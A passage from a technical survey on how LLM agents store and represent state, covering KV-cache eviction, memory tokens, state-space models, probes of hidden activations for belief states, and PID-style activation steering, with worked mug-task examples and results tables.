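The main policy keeps the model's messages and the latest 12 tool responses in the cache and drops older ones. Fu and colleagues compared it with an agent that summarizes its history when the context exceeds 96,000 or 192,000 tokens, depending on the model. The figures are averages over three research benchmarks and one software repair benchmark, with costs estimated from API prices.

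| Model | Success, summaries | Success, dropped entries | Cost per task, summaries → dropped entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 52.4% | 53.7% | 5.0 → 4.4 cents |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51.0% | 53.1% | 11.2 → 7.3 cents |
| MiroThinker-1.7-Mini | 44.1% | 45.8% | 20.4 → 14.8 cents |

The savings are a stronger result than the gains in success rate, which are small and vary between benchmarks. When the model itself selected what to drop, the success rate on 100 BrowseComp-Plus tasks rose from 52.1% to 61.0% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 56.0% to 64.0% for MiniMax-M2.7. The cost per task fell for GPT-OSS-120B but rose from 5.4 to 5.9 cents for MiniMax-M2.7, which took more turns.

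Dropping entries also changes what counts as the state. Suppose the program drops "Cabinet 1 is empty" after the model has read about the blue mug in the sink. The model computed the mug's entries while it could still attend to the cabinet line, so they may contain traces of it. If the program drops the line before the model reads about the mug, those traces can't arise. The two runs have the same text and keep entries for the same tokens, yet their caches differ, and so may their next actions. The model's behaviour therefore depends on the order of the operations as well as the tokens, which is why Fu and colleagues' system sends that order with every request. For the same reason, dropping a password from the cache doesn't guarantee that its influence is gone.

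A cache can also serve as long-term storage. *KEEP* (2026), a memory system for agents that plan physical tasks, stores memories as keys and values in ordinary computer memory and loads only the relevant segments onto the graphics processor. This avoids recomputing the keys and values, but storage still grows linearly with the number of tokens.

### Memory tokens

A memory token is a vector that takes the place of a word's embedding in the model's input. *ElasticMem* (2026) writes the input as

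X = [E(x₁), …, E(x_T), z₁, …, z_B]

where E(x) is the ordinary embedding of a token and the z's are memory tokens. They don't have to match any word in the vocabulary. In the recurrent version of the idea, the model reads one segment of text together with the old memory tokens and produces new ones, which it reads with the next segment. Training adjusts the network so that the vectors help it predict later text or reconstruct the earlier text.

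A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, enough for at most about 3,900 arbitrary tokens at 17 bits each. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how close real models come to this limit. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted one input vector until the model predicted the tokens of a chosen text from it, one after another. They counted a text as recovered if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly.

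For Llama-3.1-8B, which has vectors of this size, the longest texts recovered were 1,568 tokens for book passages and 792 for random words. Book passages can be longer because the model can predict much of their wording without the vector. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that the vector supplied about 4,900 bits of information for the longest book passages and 4,500 for random words, so most of its capacity went unused. The amount of text recovered grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

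The experiment also bears on controllability. One well-chosen input vector made a model write almost 800 random tokens in the right order, whereas the target in Bhargava and colleagues' tests was only the next token. However, the vector could take any value, while a user can only type words.

An agent can't easily use this much capacity. Kuratov and colleagues ran a separate optimization for every text, and an agent would have to repeat this whenever its history changed. Encoders that produce the vectors in one pass are much faster, but according to the paper, they can losslessly compress at most about ten tokens into each vector.

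A model may also be unable to use a stored text without reciting it first. For example, a vector that makes the model recite the mug trace from the beginning may not help it answer "Has the agent looked in every cabinet?" directly. Reciting the trace puts all its tokens back in the context window, so the vector then saves only storage. Kuratov and colleagues leave open whether their vectors are useful for other tasks.

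### Recurrent and state-space models

A recurrent model reads one token at a time and keeps only a state of fixed size. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, define the whole class with an update rule u and an output function r:

s(i) = u(s(i−1), x(i)), output = r(s(i))

A state-space model is a recurrent model whose layers use a linear update, much like the equations of control theory:

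h(i) = A(i) h(i−1) + B(i) x(i)

y(i) = C(i) h(i) + D(i) x(i)

Here x is the vector for the current token, h the layer's state and y its output. In S4, an early example, the matrices are the same for every token, while in Mamba they depend on the token. With fixed matrices and a state of d numbers, the layer is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, A^(d−1)B] has rank d, which is the textbook test for controllability. The test assumes that the inputs can be any vectors. Because a user can supply only vectors that come from tokens, and the model has nonlinear steps between layers, the test doesn't determine whether a prompt can control the whole model.

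The fixed size keeps the cost of each new token constant, but it limits exact recall. Let |S| be the number of possible states, and suppose the model must repeat a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D. Jelassi and colleagues prove that

P(error) > 1 − |S| / D^L

After reading the string, the model can copy it only from its state. Each state leads to one output, so the model can copy at most |S| of the D^L possible strings correctly. If the state is ten bits too small, the model fails on more than 99.9% of the strings. The proof depends only on the number of states, so the same limit applies to an agent that keeps a fixed number of memory tokens or a summary of limited length and can't reread the original text.

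A transformer avoids the limit because its cache grows with the string. Jelassi and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer can copy a string by finding where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the original and copying the token that follows. In their experiments, recurrent models fell short well before they ran out of capacity. When trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens, recurrent models failed almost immediately on longer ones, while transformers declined gradually. Mamba models did worse than similar-sized Pythia transformers at looking up a number in a phone book given in the prompt, although they were better at predicting ordinary text. The models tested are old and small. Agents rarely have to repeat a whole history word for word, but they do need exact file paths and error messages.

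Keeping track of changes is a separate difficulty. Suppose five mugs stand in five places and a housemate keeps swapping pairs of them. There are only 120 possible arrangements, but Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) prove in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that S4, Mamba and similar models with a fixed number of layers can't keep track of the mugs through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps. The proof assumes something widely believed but unproven, that some simple step-by-step computations can't be done in a fixed number of parallel stages. Transformers have the same limitation, but an older kind of recurrent network with nonlinear updates can do the task with one layer.

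The order of the swaps matters. If three mugs stand in the order a, b, c, swapping the first two and then the last two gives b, c, a, but the reverse order gives c, a, b. Mamba's matrices A(i) are diagonal, meaning they multiply each number in the state separately. Products of diagonal matrices are the same in any order, so they can't represent a series of swaps. Merrill and colleagues show that a full matrix that depends on the token solves the problem, and a single layer with such a matrix learned the task in their experiments. Later designs, such as DeltaProduct and RWKV-7 (both 2025), use restricted non-diagonal matrices that require less computation.

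Easier kinds of tracking don't need this change. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* finds that state-space models have exact solutions for star-free problems, a class that transformers struggle to represent exactly. Tracking whether the mug is clean is a star-free problem if each wash makes it clean and each spill makes it dirty, because only the latest event counts. Merrill and colleagues' limit applies to a single pass through the model, and an agent that writes down the new arrangement after every swap needs to work out only one swap at a time.

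The limit on copying comes from the size of the state, so no change to the matrices can remove it. Hybrid models avoid it by combining recurrent layers with some attention layers, which still have a KV cache. If only 8 of the 32 layers in the earlier example used attention, the cache for 100,000 tokens would shrink from 13.1 GB to about 3.3 GB.

### Agents with latent memory

*MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2025) adds memory tokens to a model whose weights stay fixed. At punctuation marks, a small trained component, the trigger, uses the model's hidden activations to determine whether the model should pause. If the model pauses, a second component, the weaver, turns those activations into usually two to eight vectors, and the model continues with these in its context.

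On ALFWorld, SmolLM3-3B succeeded 19% of the time without training, 55% after ordinary reinforcement learning on its weights, and 64% with MemGen, so training accounts for most of the gain. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 59%, 86% and 91%. Each query with MemGen took between 24% and 94% of the untrained model's time. The weaver mainly supplies skills learned from earlier tasks, so these results are weak evidence that a few vectors can record where the agent has already looked.

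The memory in *Memorilla* (2026) is closer to a record of the current run. On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, it raised the average score over three attempts from 0.186 with the full history alone to 0.242. Without training, the memory lowered the score to 0.153. The model, Qwen3-4B, stayed fixed in every case, so the comparison doesn't show how well the model would have done with the history alone after similar training. The agent with latent memory still read the same history as text, so the vectors helped it use the history but didn't replace it.

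*LAMB* (2026) tries to make the latent state more like a belief state. It keeps a shared state and several weighted hypotheses, updates them from the results of actions, and gives them to the model as a fixed number of tokens. In the mug task, one hypothesis might be that the house contains another mug, and a second might be that it doesn't. The paper reports competitive results on four interactive benchmarks and lower token use on ALFWorld.

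Producing the vectors also takes compute. *FlashMem* (2026) points out that many systems run a separate encoder over a history that the agent's model has already processed. It avoids this second pass by building the memory from the model's existing activations.

A developer can't check these vectors by reading them. When Zhang and colleagues forced MemGen's vectors into words, they got strings with endings such as "SOC" and "_pick". They learned more by removing groups of similar vectors. Removing one group increased planning errors, and removing another led to more badly formatted answers. *NextMem* (2026) instead trains its memory so that a model can turn it back into the original text. A developer could see that the memory still contains "the white mug is dirty", but the reconstruction wouldn't show whether the agent uses that fact.

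### Moving a latent state to another model

A developer can give a text history to a different model without converting it, but a KV cache fits only a model with the same number of layers and key-value heads and the same head dimension. *Think Before You Speak* finds such matches between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and between the 1.7B and 0.6B models. The same shape doesn't guarantee that the cached values mean the same thing in both models.

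Other pairs of models need a mapping to translate one model's cache into a form the other can use. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) finds that a linear formula can predict much of one model's cache from another's if the models belong to the same family and split text into the same tokens. For less similar models, *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) learns a mapping between chosen layers of the two. Hybrid models also have a recurrent state that must be transferred. *LatentPort* (2026) reports moving this state from a 4-billion-parameter model to a 9-billion-parameter one without having the larger model reread the text, and describes this as the first such transfer between hybrids of different sizes.

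Memory tokens have the same problem, because training fits them to one model's input space. A developer who replaces the model may have to retrain the memory system and rebuild every stored memory. Rebuilding them requires the original text, so it makes sense to keep the transcript too, which takes about 0.2 MB per 100,000 tokens.

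## Reading the agent's state from hidden activations

A developer can train a small model, called a probe, to infer facts from a KV cache or a memory token, whose numbers people can't read as they would a summary. In the mug task, a probe could take some of the activations after step 5 and estimate the probability that the white mug is clean. Probing doesn't change how the agent acts, so the estimate is a measurement, the output y in control theory.

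### Which activations

A model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers computes one such vector for every layer at every token. For an agent with a history of 50,000 tokens, "the activations" could mean any of these:

| Reading | Numbers |
|---|---|
| One layer at one token | 4,096 |
| One layer, averaged over several tokens | 4,096 |
| All layers at one token | 131,072 |
| All layers at all tokens | 6.6 billion |

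The last token of the prompt is a natural place to read the agent's state. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the last layer's vector at that position, so this vector is an exact sufficient state for predicting one token. It is not sufficient for predicting the rest of the action, because the model attends to the keys and values of earlier tokens again as it generates each new token. If the action is "take the white mug to the desk", the vector just before the first word may contain a lot of information about "take" and little about "desk".

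Averaging works best for a short phrase. Averaging the activations over the tokens of "the blue mug" gives a vector for that object in its context. Averaging over the whole history would dilute anything new, since a ten-token observation is only 0.02% of a 50,000-token history.

### Training a probe and checking what it learned

For a yes-or-no question, the usual probe is linear and computes

P(clean) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · a + c)))

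where a is the activation vector. The developer records a in many runs, labels each run by whether the mug really was clean, and chooses the weights w and the constant c that give the best estimates. To read a quantity such as a distance, the developer fits a linear formula by least squares.

Researchers keep the probe simple because the activations usually carry much of what the prompt says, and a powerful probe could work out the answer from that even if the agent's model never did. A linear probe can still overfit. With 4,096 inputs, it can fit any yes-or-no labels on 4,097 typical examples, so a perfect score on the training runs doesn't show that the model had worked out the answer, and the probe must also be tested on new runs.

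The score on new runs needs a baseline too. If 80% of the mugs are clean, a probe that always answers "clean" is right 80% of the time. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, therefore reports the share of the remaining room for improvement that a probe achieves:

recovery = (accuracy − majority accuracy) / (1 − majority accuracy)

A probe with 90% accuracy on these mugs would have a recovery of 0.5. Allchin also trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's, a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The difference, called selectivity, is small if the probe could have learned almost any labels from those activations.

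An untrained network is another useful baseline. In one experiment by Ehrlich and colleagues, probes explained at least 83% of the variation in the quantities of interest before the transformer was trained. Even with random weights, the activations carry information about which tokens the network has read, and when sequences are only eight tokens long, a linear formula can predict much of the variation from that information. After training, the figure rose above 99%, and this improvement is better evidence of what the network learned than the final score.

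With a language model, the prompt may already contain the answer. If the latest observation is "The white mug is clean", the probe may only be detecting the word "clean". A developer could test for this with runs in which the agent washes the mug and then spills coffee on it, so that "clean" is still in the history but no longer describes the mug.

### The belief states of a three-state process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether small transformers trained only to predict the next token represent a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden conditions given the history. Such a model could in principle predict the next token without tracking anything hidden.

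Their main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. In one version, with numbers from Ehrlich and colleagues, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. An ideal observer starts with a belief of one third for each state. After reading A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). After reading A and then B, it is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The general rule is

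b′ = b T(x) / (b T(x) **1**)

Here b is the old belief, written as a row of numbers, and x is the new token. The matrix T(x) contains, for every pair of states, the probability of moving from the first to the second while emitting x. Multiplying b T(x) by the column of ones, **1**, adds up its entries, and dividing by that total makes the new belief sum to 1.

Each belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Every token maps the whole triangle into a smaller region of itself. Repeating this makes the set of beliefs an observer can reach a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. This shape is a demanding test because a model is unlikely to produce it for an unrelated reason.

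Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and then fed it every possible input. At each position they recorded the 64 numbers in the residual stream after the last layer, and they calculated the true belief with the rule above. They then found the linear map

b ≈ Wa + c

with the smallest average squared error. When they plotted the mapped activations, the fractal appeared. It lay in a flat, two-dimensional part of the 64-dimensional space, and the mean squared error was about 0.0004.

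The map can't have memorised the answers, because it has only 195 adjustable numbers and there are 59,049 different sequences of ten tokens. Three checks support this. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which keeps the fractal but breaks its link to the activations, the best-fitting map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

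For Mess3, two numbers read from one layer at one position come very close to a sufficient state for predicting everything that follows. For another process, Random-Random-XOR, the state had to be read from more of the network. This process emits bits in groups of three, where the first two are random and the third is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Suppose an observer knows that the latest token was the first bit of a group. Whether that bit was 0 or 1, each of the next two bits on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the next two bits always match after a 0 and always differ after a 1. The observer's beliefs in these two cases therefore give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the next two tokens together.

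The trained transformer distinguished such beliefs. The distances between its representations matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). However, no single layer contained the full set of 36 beliefs. Shai and colleagues found it only when they joined the vectors of all layers at a position. The last layer needs only the information that matters for the next token, so a probe there can miss a fact the agent will need later, such as the line about cabinet 1 in the mug task.

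It wasn't obvious that a transformer would do this, because it can look back at the first bit when it needs it, while a recurrent network has to store that bit to use it later. The representation also doesn't have to be linear. A hand-built transformer has since predicted Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

These networks model much simpler processes than an LLM agent does, with only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For ordinary language, a full belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model would have to compress it. Nobody could check the compressed version, because the true beliefs would be impossible to calculate. Shai and colleagues also tested only whether the network represents the beliefs, not whether it updates them by Bayes' rule.

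### Beliefs about agents that interact

An agent's transcript records at least two parties, the agent and its surroundings, and each responds to the other. Ehrlich and colleagues studied a small version of this interaction by connecting two probabilistic machines in a loop, so that each one's output was the other's input, and training a four-layer transformer to predict the exchange. One machine was a form of Mess3, and the other had two hidden states and two outputs.

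A belief about both machines at once also has to cover the output still on its way from one to the other. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, or 11 independent numbers. But Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the observer sees every exchanged token and starts with independent beliefs about the two machines, the beliefs stay independent:

P(first machine, second machine) = P(first machine) × P(second machine)

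The observer can then store the two beliefs separately, which takes only 2 + 3 = 5 numbers. Linear probes recovered both from the last layer with R² of at least 0.99.

The saving from keeping separate beliefs grows quickly with the number of machines. In a loop of N machines that pass messages around, a joint belief takes up to 9^N − 1 numbers and separate beliefs take 8N. For five machines, that is 59,048 against 40. Ehrlich and colleagues measured how many dimensions account for 95% of the variation in the activations. For three or more machines, the number in the trained transformers was within one of the number expected for separate beliefs. Joint beliefs would have needed 19 dimensions for three machines and 124 for five. Doubling or halving the width of the residual stream barely changed the result.

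Hiding part of the exchange made the problem harder. In another pair of machines, the exact beliefs took 8 dimensions when the observer saw both outputs and about 22 when it saw only one, because an observer who misses one side's messages can no longer work out each machine's state separately. Transformers trained on the incomplete exchange used about 27 dimensions on average, compared with 16 for the complete one, although the figures varied a good deal. Dropping an agent's own actions from its history to save tokens might likewise leave the agent with less text but a more complicated state to infer.

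The beliefs also affected the predictions. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one machine in the first loop with a different one, the output moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule predicts for the new belief. The same edit worked much less well in loops with a third type of machine, and in one case it made the output worse than no edit, for reasons they have not found. They had to fit a new map from beliefs to activations for these edits, because the directions that a probe finds sometimes reflect the belief but have little influence on the output.

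Their transformers were small and saw only synthetic data, and they leave open whether pretrained language models separate beliefs in the same way.

### Values that an agent represents but doesn't use

*Represented but Not Used* studies language-model agents rather than toy networks. It examines whether, when an agent chooses badly, its activations lack the information needed to choose well. The study used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on two tasks.

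In Grid, the agent has 24 moves to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 map and sees only the four cells next to it. The smallest model reached the goal on 13% of maps, and in 81% of its runs it alternated between two actions. A linear probe on the vector at the last prompt token recovered the whole known map, with all 25 cells right, in 72% to 80% of cases. This is limited evidence of a map inside the model, because the prompt already listed every cell the agent had seen and the model only had to carry that list forward to the last token.

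A second probe estimated the value of each move, defined as the negative length of the shortest path to the goal after that move, treating unseen cells as free. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the probe compared two products the agent could click, using activations averaged over the tokens that name each product in the prompt. The better click was the one with the higher average reward over 40 sampled continuations. In both tasks, the activations were recorded before the model wrote anything.

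The table shows how often the probe and the agent's own choice picked the better action.

| Task and model | Both right | Only probe right | Only agent right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
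| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

When the agents in Grid made mistakes, the probe could nearly always decode the right answer from the same activations. An agent in the mug task might similarly carry a dirty mug to the desk even though a probe ranks "wash the mug" higher.

How surprising this result is depends on whether the model or the probe computed the values. The probe learned from 1,200 maps labeled with the correct distances, while the agent had only its prompt. In the study, the probe beats a simple rule that ignores obstacles, even where the agent must take a detour, so the activations probably contain more than the positions of the agent and the goal. But that rule is a weak baseline. Training the same probe directly on the list of known cells would show how much of the path-finding a linear formula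 can do without the model.

In WebShop, the agents chose the better of two products 49% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance. This may be partly because of how the pairs were chosen. Each pair came from the product the model would have clicked and others it often picked when sampling, which tends to select cases where it had no strong preference. The sampled rewards are also noisy.

The gap might be smaller for agents that reason at length before they act. A model that writes "the path to the right is blocked" before it moves has turned a hidden value into text it can use when generating later tokens. The Qwen models have no thinking mode, and the study ran GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort. All three models are also much less capable than current frontier models.

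Still, a value that a probe can read clearly doesn't always affect what the agent does. In the study, editing activations along the probe's direction had a small and inconsistent effect on the agent's choices, as expected from Ehrlich and colleagues' experience with probe directions.

### What reward training does to the readable state

One might expect a reinforcement learning agent that earns high rewards to have learned the state of its task. Allchin tested this with hidden automata, small machines whose state changes with every symbol. At each step, either the agent or chance picks the symbol. The agent sees all the symbols but never the state, and receives a reward only if the machine ends in an accepting state.

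In the simplest task, the symbols are 0 and 1 and the agent must end with an even number of 1s. An agent that controls a random half of the steps and keeps count wins whenever it controls the last step and half of the time otherwise, so the best possible success rate is 75%. Allchin can calculate this limit and knows the true state at every step, and can therefore measure reward and state separately.

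Most of the experiments used small recurrent networks with about 63,000 weights. Supervised training showed that these networks can represent the state perfectly, so any failure comes from training on reward. With a weak learning method, the network got no more reward than random play on the counting task, and a probe of its activations predicted the state one percentage point more accurately than always guessing the most common state. A stronger method, PPO, raised the reward from 66% to 79% of the best possible and the probe's advantage to 13 points, compared with 46 points under supervised training.

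Probe accuracy can be high even when the reward is low. In a task where the symbols must end with 1000, the probe was 62 points better than guessing, but the network earned only 41% of the best possible reward. On an automaton derived from the checksum in product barcodes, the reward was also poor, and the probe was barely better than guessing. A developer therefore needs the probe result as well as the reward to tell whether a network lacks a readable state or has one but controls badly.

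The structure of the task partly predicted when recovery would fail. In automata without merging states, no symbol ever leads two different states to the same next state, so the network has to keep track of the whole sequence. Swapping mugs between places merges no states, but washing does, because a washed mug is clean whatever it was before. Recovery was below 0.5 for 86 of 103 new automata without merging states. Merging states didn't guarantee recovery, since it was also below 0.5 for 20 of the 50 automata that had them. In only 2 of these 106 failures did the network still earn high reward.

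Allchin then gave similar tasks to Qwen2.5 models as text, with no reasoning before each action, and calls this a feasibility check. One task was to track the remainder when a binary number is divided by five. Before PPO training, a probe on the 3-billion-parameter model identified the correct remainder after eight symbols 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Training made little difference. In three runs, the probe ended 30 to 43 points above chance, about where it had started, and the reward never rose steadily.

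In a task with remainders after division by seven, the agent's reward climbed close to the maximum in five of six runs and then collapsed in four of them. The table shows the same 3-billion-parameter model at four moments, with a probe at the token where the agent chooses. Chance accuracy for the probe is between 14% and 20%, and random play earns 18% of the maximum reward.

| Moment | Reward, share of the best possible | Probe accuracy |
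|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21% | 87% |
| Near the peak of one run | 96% | 100% |
| The same run, 15 updates later | 86% | 46% |
| Another run, after its collapse | 6% | 78% |

The state was easy to read both when the agent played almost at random and after its behaviour had collapsed. It was hardest to read at a point when the agent was doing well. With a pretrained model, an above-chance probe score therefore means little, and the score should be compared with the one before training.

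The scores also call for caution because two symbols give only 256 sequences of length eight, so runs held out from the probe's training may repeat sequences it was trained on. The selectivity check eases this concern. For the remainders of five, the trained agents' probes scored 26 to 59 points higher than probes trained on arbitrary labels.

Longer sequences were much harder. Allchin trained Qwen2.5 models directly to report the state. With remainders of three, five and seven, recovery fell from 0.48–0.62 after 8 symbols to 0.13–0.25 after 24. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. An agent allowed to write down each intermediate result avoids most of this difficulty, as with the swapped mugs.

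### Why one-to-one activations are not enough

Even when a probe misses a fact, the activations may still contain it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) claims that different prompts lead to different activations, which is what "injective" means here, so someone could in principle recover the prompt from the activations.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) also treats language models as invertible for prompts made of real tokens, provided that someone can find the inverse. Such prompts are a tiny part of the space of possible input vectors. Across the whole space, some different inputs certainly give the same output, because transformers are built from operations that are not one-to-one. A normalisation layer, for instance, gives practically the same output for a vector and for twice that vector.

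A short argument makes injectivity plausible. If the network uses only smooth functions, the difference between two prompts' final vectors is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of landing in. Only finitely many prompts fit in a context window, so random weights will almost surely give each prompt a different final vector, as long as some choice of weights separates each pair. Trained weights are not drawn at random, so a full proof must also show that training doesn't lead to one of the exceptions.

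The argument also holds for an untrained network, so injectivity is no evidence that a model has understood anything. It even holds if each final vector is reduced to a single number, a weighted sum of its entries, using the same random weights for every prompt. Different prompts will almost surely give different sums, but the sum would not be a useful state. The sums for the histories "the mug is dirty" and "the mug is clean" might differ only in the ninth decimal place, where the slightest noise would hide the difference.

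Computers store activations with finite precision, so a single activation vector can hold only a limited amount of information. As with embeddings, many long histories must map to the same vector. The full set of activations across all positions avoids this limit, but it is much larger than the text.

A state can be sufficient for prediction even if the history that produced it can't be recovered. An observer of the Random-Random-XOR process needs only the current belief, one of 36, to predict what comes next, although many different histories can lead to the same belief. Likewise, a small probe reading doesn't have to preserve every word of the agent's past to be sufficient.

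### What a reading misses and what it requires

Changing only the token position at which a probe reads activations can change the conclusion. After one of the collapses in Allchin's language-model runs, a linear probe found the state 54% of the time at the token where the agent chooses and 81% of the time at the end of the preceding log. A developer who had probed only the choice token would have concluded that much of the state was gone.

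Linear probes also miss facts that the network stores in a nonlinear form. In another of these runs, a linear probe read the state correctly 62% of the time, and a small neural network given the same input was correct 99% of the time. After a different collapse, however, the more flexible probe scored 21% and the linear one 80%, presumably because the flexible probe had learned details that didn't carry over to new runs. A low score means that one kind of probe read the information poorly in one place, and can't show that the information is absent.

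A high probe score doesn't show that the agent uses the information. Testing this requires changing the activation and checking whether the action changes as expected. Allchin did this with five networks trained on the same task, all of which had a readable state. The edit produced the expected action in 4% of cases for the least responsive network and 47% for the most responsive, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. Two of the five responded no more to the edit than to random changes, and a developer relying on a probe would have had little warning that the networks differed in this way.

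Running a probe takes about 4,000 multiplications, compared with the billions that the model performs for each token. Getting the activations is harder, because most models that companies offer only through a text interface don't expose them. Each probe is also fitted to one layer of one model, so a new version of the model needs a new probe.

Labels can take even more work to produce. Grid's distances come from a simple calculation, but WebShop needed 40 simulated continuations for every product the probe compared. For a coding agent, someone would have to judge thousands of runs, deciding for example whether the bug was fixed. The runs should also cover more than the agent's usual behaviour. An agent's own play may reach nearly every state but visit some more often than others, which can inflate a probe's score. When Allchin tested the networks on random play instead of their own, recovery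 on the remainder-of-five task fell from 0.48 to 0.26. A mug probe trained and tested only on runs that go well could likewise look better than it is, and would be least reliable when the agent makes an unusual mistake.

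## Controlling hidden activations with feedback

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, whereas a probe only measures them. Steering usually adds a vector to the residual stream, without changing the weights or the prompt. If the size of that vector depends on the measured activations, the program that adds it is a feedback controller. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use standard methods from control theory to design such controllers.

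### The layers as a system to control

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, describe the system as

z(k+1) = φ_k(z(k)) + u(k)

The state z(k) is the residual-stream vector at the last token as it enters layer k, φ_k is the layer's entire computation, and the input u(k) is the vector the controller adds. Each time step is one layer, so the controller runs from start to finish within the computation of a single token.

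The controller also needs an error. A common method is to run the model on two sets of prompts, such as harmless and toxic ones, average the activations of each set at every layer, and subtract one average from the other. Let v be this difference, rescaled to length 1. The feature reading is v · z, and the error is β* − v · z, where β* is the target. Skifstad and colleagues prove that (β* − v · z)v is the smallest vector that moves the reading to the target. Suppose a developer has found a direction for "wash before placing" in the mug task. If the reading is 2 and the target is 5, the controller adds 3v.

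Simpler methods can be described the same way. Activation addition adds the same multiple of the difference vector on every run, regardless of the reading. Directional ablation subtracts (v · z)v, which is the correction above with a target of zero, so the change it makes depends on the current activation.

### Proportional control and the error it leaves

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, show that both of these methods can be read as proportional control, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the error. So can Mean-AcT, a method that computes the difference vector for each layer after steering the layers before it. Their error e(k) is the average activation over prompts with the wanted property minus the average over prompts without it. It approximately follows

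e(k+1) = A(k)e(k) − A(k)u(k) + w(k)

A(k) is the average Jacobian of the layer, a matrix that gives the change in each output number for a small change in each input number. The disturbance w(k) arises because each prompt has its own Jacobian and its own error, and the average of their products is not the product of their averages.

A version with one number in place of each vector makes the problem visible. Let A = 1 and w = 0.1, start from an error of 1, and set the correction to half the error. The next errors are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and they level off at 0.2. At that point the controller removes 0.1 per layer and the disturbance adds 0.1 back. The error can't settle at zero, because the correction would then be zero too and the disturbance would push the error up again. The general formula for the steady error is

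e = w / (1 − A(1 − p))

where p is the proportional gain. Raising p from 0.5 to 1.5 cuts the steady error from 0.2 to about 0.07, but the error then swings from 1 to −0.4 in the first layer.

PID Steering, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, adds an integral and a derivative term:

u(k) = K_p e(k) + K_i [e(0) + … + e(k−1)] + K_d [e(k) − e(k−1)]

The integral term uses a running sum of past errors, which can stay above zero after the current error reaches zero. The table continues the example with K_p = 0.5, K_i = 0.2 and K_d = 0.3.

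| Layer | P | PI | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| 5 | 0.23 | −0.40 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.21 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| 8 | 0.20 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| Limit | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

With the integral term, the sum settles at 0.5, and 0.2 × 0.5 cancels the disturbance exactly. Before that, the large early errors make the sum too large, which drives the error down to −0.40. The derivative term weakens the correction while the error is falling quickly, and here it limits the overshoot to −0.37.

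The benefit of the derivative term depends on the gains. Nguyen and colleagues state a theorem that the derivative term never increases the first overshoot, but this can't hold in general if overshoot means the lowest value reached. With K_i = 0.1 in the same example, the lowest value is −0.16 without the derivative term and −0.18 with it. The derivative term slows the fall towards zero, so the integral has longer to build up.

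The integral term also has limits. In the full vector version, it can cancel only the part of the disturbance that lies in directions the layer's Jacobian can produce. It also takes many layers to reduce the error. In the example, the PI error stays within 0.04 of zero only from layer 16 onward, and many models have just 30 or 40 layers, each with a different A and w.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method by giving models 1,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection that tends to draw out offensive text. On Gemma2-2B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.17% without steering to 0.68% with sequential Mean-AcT and 0.51% with PID Steering. On Llama3-8B, it fell from 5.80% to 1.21% and 0.72%, respectively. PID Steering's advantage over Mean-AcT is about the size of the variation between runs. Steering reduced other abilities only slightly. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU,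 a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell from 65.3 to 64.5. Its perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 9.06 to 9.56.

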